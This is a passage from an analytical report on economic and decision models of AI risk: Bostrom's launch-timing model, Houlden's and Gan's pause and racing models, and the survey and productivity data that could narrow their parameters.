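Bostrom's model counts years of life and leaves out economic growth. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch they would have 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now therefore lengthens the average life as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If AI added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33 percent.

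Waiting can still be better than launching at once. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterward (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. The wait that maximizes expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the launch point is a 19 percent risk of killing everyone.

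| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5 percent | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

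Waits are longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. (The published table has a misprint. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

Other assumptions about what people value also change the wait. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait is 6.7 years, and if each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, it is 8.4 years. These assumptions change the wait much more when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, there is no wait without discounting, a 29-year wait with it, no wait when life after the launch is also twice as good, and a 4.4-year wait when each additional year is worth less.

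Bostrom also considers a version in which progress is fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The first 16 months cut the risk roughly in half. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. If people could also build the system sooner, they often should, because the period of fastest progress would start earlier. Bostrom assumes these rates to describe a plausible pattern and does not estimate them from data.

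Safety tests let people launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails, instead of committing to a fixed date. In the version where the system already exists, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. The improvement is small because Bostrom assumes weak tests that cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

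The average also leaves out conflicts between people with different life expectancies. By the same formula, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live 10 more years would want to launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more would wait until it fell to 13 percent.

### Whose deaths count

The main objection to Bostrom's model is that it ignores everyone not yet born. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls this abhorrent under present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom replies that concern for grandchildren favors waiting but concern for grandparents favors speed, and that the view in the paper is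 only one part of a fuller ethical theory. He states in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any policy.

Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 percent. Life expectancy for people now alive would still be about 1,000 years. How much people would actually give up is less clear. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the most direct way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

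A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still, because individual deaths during the delay no longer count against waiting. The only reason to launch sooner is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers, which a safe superintelligence might remove. In the simplest version of this calculation, the planner should launch when AI risk falls to b/(b + r), where b is the yearly hazard from everything else and r is the yearly rate at which AI risk falls. Toby Ord's estimates imply a b of about 0.09 percent. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the planner waits 30 years and launches at a risk of 0.8 percent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment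 risk*, uses this kind of trade-off and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational, but warns that selfish actors would accept more.

The figure of 1,400 years has also been criticized, but it hardly affects the wait. Even if a successful launch ended death, the launch point with 10 percent yearly progress would still be a 19 percent risk. The formula depends on how much a successful launch would lower the death rate, which cannot be more than today's rate of 2.5 percent a year.

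In Bostrom's model, a 10-year lag between launch and cures would also barely change the optimal launch date, because people would have to live through the lag whenever the launch happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a lag too, with a one-year pause in science affecting survival only some years later, when medical progress starts to arrive late.

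Medical progress without superintelligence would matter more, because it would make waiting less deadly. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as a superintelligent system existed, before anyone launched it, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate and a starting risk of 50 percent. At a 1.5 percent discount rate, it would be 15 years. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such progress is.

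### A pause in Jones's growth model

Bostrom also cites Houlden's (2024) extension of Jones's model, in which each year of using AI brings faster growth and some risk of extinction. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when AI is off, so stopping no longer means stagnation. With 10 percent growth from AI, a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction and nearly logarithmic utility, this change cuts the time people should run the AI from 37 years to 15.

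Houlden then models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on the discounted value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent, depending on risk aversion and the discount rate. The pause helps only when risk aversion is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent.

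The third exercise lets people choose the length of the pause, while the yearly risk falls by about 10 percent for each year they wait. Houlden's original table gave a pause of zero in many cases, but the code had stopped at solutions that were better only than nearby ones. In August 2025, Houlden reported that corrected code finds non-zero pauses in some of those cases, but left the old table in place.

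With a γ of 2, 30 percent growth from AI and a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent, the model's equations give a best pause of about 14 years at a 2 percent discount rate and about 5 years at 4 percent. The pause raises welfare by only about 1 percent in the first case and a quarter of a percent in the second. With gains this small, a slightly different assumption about safety progress could change the length of the best pause by years.

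### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Bostrom and Houlden let the risk fall at a chosen rate, whereas Gan models the research that lowers it. The model covers the takeoff period and has four parts:

- **Compute.** A laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.
- **Capability.** An index rises from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, and AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as AI at the start with the same computing power.
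- **Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model.
- **Hazard.** The monthly hazard is [h + k × v] × e^(−S), where v is the speed of capability growth. The first term, h, is the danger of having the current model in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one.

A laboratory that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level, exposed to the risks of the model already in use.

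Cutting research delays completion less than one might expect. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lowering x from 50 to 25 percent increases the time to completion only from 18 to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more computing power. Completion takes 28 months when x is 10 percent and 46 months when it is 1 percent.

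In the paper's application of this model to a race, three competing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4 percent. By the formula above, that rule would leave less than 0.1 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a ban. The joint payoff excludes what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months is not an estimate of what would be best for society.

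Most of the speed comes from competition for a commercial prize. Removing the prize while each laboratory still ignores the danger it creates for the others closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. Removing the prize closes less of the gap if laboratories are first made to account for the danger to others. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. In the paper's sensitivity runs, which include takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months, removing the prize first always closes most of the gap.

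Customers can lose little from a delay at the start. A laboratory that begins a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of it instead of half. Of Gan's policies that keep the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling, the one with the smallest loss to customers has the laboratory spend the first 7.5 months on safety research alone. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service under that policy.

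That result assumes Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research. Staying under the ceiling requires enough safety knowledge to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57. At the fitted productivity, gaining that knowledge takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety. The laboratory has at most 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 before a rival could overtake it. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

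### When a rival does not wait

The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, fits a model to that estimate. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. It has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Nobody has measured the 81 percent figure, which comes from the fitting.

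A pause by one country can increase the total danger. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's, because the leader slows down late in the takeoff period and the follower catches up at a high level of capability. A joint pause avoids this but becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. A country that cheats at the start could reach the frontier in 12 months, while one that cheats after two years could do so in less than six. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start.

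These durations depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. But the mechanism is a problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as 19 months.

### How long the takeoff might last

Gan's 18-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The project's published forecasts have medians ranging from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

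Older forecasts were much slower. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow machines able to do most human jobs. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance within 2 years and 75 percent within 30. Among the most-cited researchers, they were 5 and 50 percent. Gan's takeoff starts from a less capable system that automates only AI engineering, so by the experts' estimates it should take even longer. But the experts answered before modern language models existed, and recent signs that AI is speeding up AI research are a good reason to give their forecasts little weight.

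The length of the takeoff affects the risk even if nobody slows down on purpose. Suppose the takeoff lasts five years instead of 18 months, with every stage lengthened proportionally and safety research progressing at the same monthly rate. Gan's equations then give a catastrophe probability of about 17 percent instead of 75 percent. A modeler who combines the 75 percent figure with one of the longer forecasts must assume that the technology is more dangerous, or safety research less productive, than Gan does.

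Some plausible inputs do not fit the racing model at all. Gan sets the strength of competition so that laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. No value achieves this if

- the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months,
- the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent,
- the risk after a 12-month pause is above about 49 percent, or
- more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from models already in use.

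The shortest median forecast of the takeoff period, 9 months, does not meet the first condition, and the 5 to 10 percent risk reported in surveys of AI researchers does not meet the second. Under some of the best-known forecasts, therefore, the model cannot reproduce the behavior it assumes. This does not mean that laboratories would stop racing, because with a short takeoff, keeping competition at its original strength produces an even faster race.

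### What a month of safety research is worth

At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard in Gan's model by a net 0.083, which would reduce a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent. By Gan's equations, the additional learning lowers the hazard by about 0.11, while the longer exposure to existing models raises it by about 0.03.

The benefit therefore falls faster than the productivity of safety research. The table shows how the first month of delay changes the probability of catastrophe for three starting values. It assumes that laboratories slow capability research and keep 5 percent of their computing power on safety.

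| Later hazard removed by a month of safety research | Starting at 75 percent | Starting at 25 percent | Starting at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 percent (Gan's fitted value) | −2.1 points | −1.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 4.2 percent | −0.7 points | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |
| 2.1 percent | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| None | +0.6 points | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a month of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe only a third as much. If it is a quarter as productive, delay has no effect on the risk, and below that, delay increases it.

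In Bostrom's model, about 0.2 percent of people die each month, and the planner in the first table of this section would accept a month's delay to reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points or less. At Gan's fitted value, a month's delay reduces risk by more than both of these amounts for all three starting risks. At half that value and a starting risk of 10 percent, the reduction only offsets the deaths during the delay in Bostrom's model, though the planner would still accept the delay.

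The evidence for 8.3 percent is weak because Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the group had put the risk under strict regulation at 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give about 3.6 percent a month, and a month of delay would be worth only a quarter as much. Gan also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that safety researchers can now achieve much more because they have better models. He may well be right, but their earlier rate of progress is unknown, so the improved rate is too.

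The models also differ on whether safety research stays productive. Gan's 8.3 percent a month compounds to a 64 percent reduction in a year, compared with about 43 percent in the first year of Bostrom's phased version and 10 percent in Houlden's. Gan's and Bostrom's figures are fairly close for a delay of a few months. But over the 51 additional months of Gan's common rule, a constant 8.3 percent removes about 99 percent of later hazard, while Bostrom's rates remove only 55 percent of the risk because progress soon slows. The case for a pause of several years therefore depends on safety research staying productive long after the easiest problems are solved, and none of these models includes data on whether it does.

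## Which data would narrow the ranges

New data can narrow the range for a disputed parameter only if the competing values lead to differences large enough to observe. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the differences don't become that large until about 2028.

### When the scenarios separate

In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, adoption rises along logistic curves from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 20, 40 or 60 percent at the start of 2030. The ratio of cases with AI to cases without it starts at 0.111 (1 to 9) and grows by a factor of 1.26, 1.67 or 2.10 a year. By mid-2027 it is 0.140, 0.185 or 0.234, so adoption is 12, 16 or 19 percent. The lower half of the table multiplies adoption by the share of work AI can affect, which follows its own logistic curve.

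| Measure and scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, modest | 10 percent | 12 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| Adoption, substantial | 10 percent | 16 percent | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Adoption, extreme | 10 percent | 19 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI, modest | 1.4 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 4 percent |
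| Share of all work done with AI, substantial | 1.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 5.3 percent | 12 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI, extreme | 1.4 percent | 4.5 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

In mid-2027, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only 7 percentage points of adoption. The Census Bureau's figures for late 2025 vary by twice that much, from 18 to 32 percent, depending on what they count. Sampling error is a smaller problem than these differences in definition, because a random sample of 1,000 workers measures a rate near 16 percent to within about 2 points, which is just enough to separate neighboring scenarios.

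The scenarios also differ in how fast adoption grows, so definitions matter less if an agency repeats the same question. But two existing series also give conflicting growth rates, and neither measures exactly what the model needs. The Census series on firms has a slope of 0.50 a year, almost exactly the substantial scenario's 0.51. The share of working hours that AI saves rose by about 38 percent in the year to early 2026, which is closer to the modest scenario. The share of work done with AI grows by 37 percent in the first year of that scenario and doubles in the first year of the substantial one.

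An error in the starting value could also hide the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios. If people already used AI in 13 percent of cases in mid-2026, the modest scenario's growth rate would bring adoption to 16 percent a year later. The substantial scenario reaches the same level in that year from a start of 10 percent.

National productivity figures will be even less informative in the first year. The model's equations give TFP growth of roughly 1.1, 1.3 or 2.1 percent in the year to mid-2027, but recessions and other ordinary events often move annual TFP growth by a percentage point or more.

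### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; revised journal version, Nordhaus 2021) proposes tests for whether the economy is heading toward explosive growth. Nordhaus treats growth of more than 20 percent a year as the mark of a singularity.

The theory behind the tests depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, firms shift toward the input that improves fastest, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, better computers eventually make little difference. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth explodes after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income.

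The table compares the results in Nordhaus's draft with an update from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Faster productivity growth | No: 1 percent a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s | No evidence |
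| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but 80 percent only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Rising share of computers, software and other information capital | Yes, but more than 100 years away | Mild evidence for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Fast productivity growth that official data miss | No sign in other industries | Dropped, for lack of regular estimates |

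Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fall fastest, using 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the published version Nordhaus also looked for rapidly falling capital prices and accelerating wages, and found neither.

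One participant in that discussion objects that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. For example, Nordhaus found that the capital share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 and extended that line to 2100. But in the accelerating simulation, a capital share of 40 percent also rises by about half a point a year at first, so the early stage of a singularity could look like recent history. If capital's productivity grew by 50 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the share would go from 40 to 80 percent in less than 20 years.

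The elasticity test could also miss an acceleration, because growth in task-based models such as Jones and Tonetti's can become explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

### What the 2026 data show

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 American series, including output growth, real interest rates, electricity generation and the three tests it keeps from Nordhaus. In May 2026, seven series showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, the 10-year real interest rate had moved from no evidence to mild evidence, leaving six series with none, four with mild and two with strong. The lab found no decisive evidence in either month.

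For each series, the researchers fit a trend to data through 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level and simulate ordinary fluctuations around it. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong. A series that keeps rising at its old pace will therefore eventually count as strong. The lab describes both strong series, the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital, as continuing their historical upward trends. These trends may be early stages of a transformation, but they began long before modern AI.

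The labor share shows a similar pattern. Haver Analytics calculates that, excluding production taxes, it fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, and finds that AI caused no further fall through early 2026. The official labor share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, which leaves 47 percent for capital. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year from there, it would reach 80 percent around 2097, so a decade of new data barely changes Nordhaus's date.

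Data on the capital share could show fairly soon whether the extreme scenario is happening, but not the other two. The share rises by an average of 4.2 points a year in the extreme scenario, 1.1 in the substantial one and less than 0.2 in the modest one. The modest scenario's rise is slower than the trend since 2000, so a modest effect of AI would be indistinguishable from the other influences on the share.

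Computing investment has changed more visibly. Information-processing equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its early-2000s level. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, although computer imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

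Soto and colleagues suggest watching the gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. So far, productivity trends in both groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be an earlier sign than a rise in the national average, but it would be weaker evidence than it seems, because industries such as information may have had different trends before AI.

### Measuring jobs, hours and earnings

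Most trials of AI measure how much faster people do a single task. Suppose programmers write code 40 percent faster with AI, and coding takes up 30 percent of their week. The time for the whole job falls by only 8.6 percent, or by less than 6 percent if they spend another 3 percent of the week checking the AI's work. Soto and colleagues give this difference between tasks and jobs as one reason gains in experiments may not show up in national productivity.

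A more useful trial would give AI to randomly chosen teams and measure how much finished work they deliver over several months and how much time they spend on corrections. Large employers could run such trials with university researchers or AI companies and have results within about a year. The results would apply to the AI the teams used, which may be out of date by then. They wouldn't show whether lower costs lead customers to buy more, so they could not predict employment. The Census Bureau already publishes data on time saved, as reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), but a randomized trial would not have to rely on workers' own estimates.

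For adoption, the most useful number would be the share of work that people do with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, which reaches about 60,000 households: whether people used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. A longer annual supplement would cover how many minutes a day they use it and how many extra hours they would need without it. The survey also records employment and pay, so researchers could directly compare these for users and non-users.

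The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments until September 8 on its own plan to collect data on AI use. It intends to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), though in July it still needed clearance from the White House budget office. Participants describe everything they did over 24 hours, so the answers would connect AI use to particular activities. Results for a full year usually come out the following summer, so the first would arrive in mid-2028, when the scenarios are far enough apart for a good measurement to tell them apart.

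Surveys of workers, however, miss work that AI has taken over completely, because no worker remains to report the hours. The more automation there is, the more modelers need records from AI companies, such as Anthropic's index of how people use Claude. But Bick and colleagues at the St. Louis Fed find that measures based on chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests common standards for such data, which the Labor Department's planned research hub on AI and work could coordinate.

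Measuring how much income displaced workers lose requires following the same people for years. State unemployment insurance agencies receive quarterly earnings records for almost all American employees, but most states don't ask employers for occupation or hours. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding those fields. Nine senators had instead suggested adding questions about occupations and wages to the government's survey of job openings and turnover. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month, which is too few to study most occupations. The extra questions might also make fewer of them respond.

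Linked records could also help settle a disagreement over why junior hiring has declined. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one study in which junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI, and another in which exposure to remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. If researchers knew a worker's occupation and whether the employer uses AI, they could compare junior accountants at firms with and without AI. But the comparison would not prove that AI caused the difference, since firms might adopt AI because they were already restructuring.

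Payroll companies provide faster but narrower data. ADP's monthly data cover more than 26 million workers, and Stanford uses them to update its employment dashboard every month. But the dashboard follows a fixed group of firms, so it misses workers whose employers closed and hiring by new companies built around AI.

Better wage records would let researchers measure first-year losses about a year after a layoff, but measuring lasting losses would take a decade. For graduates who never find a first job, the best source may be the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which will start following a new group of young Americans in 2027. Their answers will take years to show how AI affected their careers.

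Congress could speed up some of this data collection. The AI DATA Act, described by Senator Kelly's office (2026), would modernize several Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys to track technological change, and the House has a related bill, the *AWARE Act* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Forecasts and safety research

Better survey questions can show why forecasters disagree, although no survey can measure an arrival date in advance. Suppose two economists both expect average growth of 3 percent a year, and both expect 2 percent if highly capable AI doesn't arrive. The first gives the AI a 20 percent chance of arriving and expects 7 percent growth if it does. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and expects 3.25 percent. If the AI arrives, the first economist's forecast rises by 4 percentage points and the second's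 by only 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute or a similar group could put such conditional questions to the same panel every six months, keeping the definitions fixed so that any change in the answers would reflect a change in the panel's views. The answers would still be judgments, but the panel's record on questions that resolve within a year or two would help modelers decide how much weight to give them.

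Measuring the monthly progress of safety research would be harder. Laboratories or government safety institutes could keep a fixed collection of AI models with known faults, some of them not disclosed to the researchers, and test the best methods on it every quarter. If the share of faults they missed fell from 20 to 15 percent in three months, the monthly improvement would be about 9 percent, close to the 8.3 percent in Gan's model. A year of tests would give a first estimate and show whether progress was slowing.

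A result near zero on this test would be strong evidence against Gan's value, because if methods do not improve on known faults, they are unlikely to improve on unknown ones. But the test would not measure the risk of catastrophe itself, since more capable models may fail in ways that the collection doesn't include, and researchers might get better at the test without making AI safer.

### What to measure first

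A measurement is most valuable when the number is uncertain and a different value would change a decision. In Gan's model, a planner with logarithmic utility is deciding whether to delay AI by a month when the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent. The delay lowers that risk by 1.3 percentage points if a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, and raises it by 0.4 points if the research achieves nothing. The lost growth is as bad as 0.03 to 0.1 points of added risk, depending on whether AI would raise annual growth to 5 or 15 percent.

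Suppose the planner considers the two possibilities for safety research equally likely and uses the higher cost. The delay then gains 1.2 points or loses 0.5, an average gain of 0.35, so the planner accepts it. With an accurate measurement of safety research, the planner would delay only if the research worked, and the average gain would be half of 1.2, or 0.6 points. The measurement is worth the difference, 0.25 points of risk, if it takes no extra time.

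Of the growth rate, the number of people who die each year, and the productivity of safety research, only the last is both poorly known and able to reverse the planner's choice. The planner makes the same choice at 5 and at 15 percent growth, so knowing the exact rate would not help. The number of deaths matters to the decision in Bostrom's model, but demographers already know it well.

The table applies the same reasoning to other parameters.

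| Parameter | Values that models use | Decision it could change | Earliest useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of safety research | About 0.9 to 8.3 percent a month | Whether to delay AI | About a year after testing starts |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 to unlimited | Whether workers as a group need compensation | Partly available now |
| Adoption by 2030 | 20 to 60 percent | When to expand retraining and unemployment benefits | 2028 |
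| Pay cut after changing occupation | 0 to 20 percent | How much support to give each displaced worker | A year after layoffs for the first losses |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks | 0.3 to 0.6 | Few decisions while AI only halves the cost of tasks | When AI does many tasks for almost nothing |

The elasticity of capital supply deserves more attention because some of the data already exist. Soto and colleagues list public series on chip prices, chip production and spending on computers. If the amount of computing equipment grew by 30 percent while its rental price rose by 10 percent, the elasticity would be about 3, the value in the model. This estimate is reliable only if rising demand caused both changes. If cheaper production methods also expanded supply, the estimate would be too high.

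Deadlines can also justify measuring something early. The designers of the new youth survey are testing its questionnaire this year, and interviews begin in 2027. If they leave out questions about AI, they can add them in a later round, but they will have no reliable record of how participants used AI at the start.
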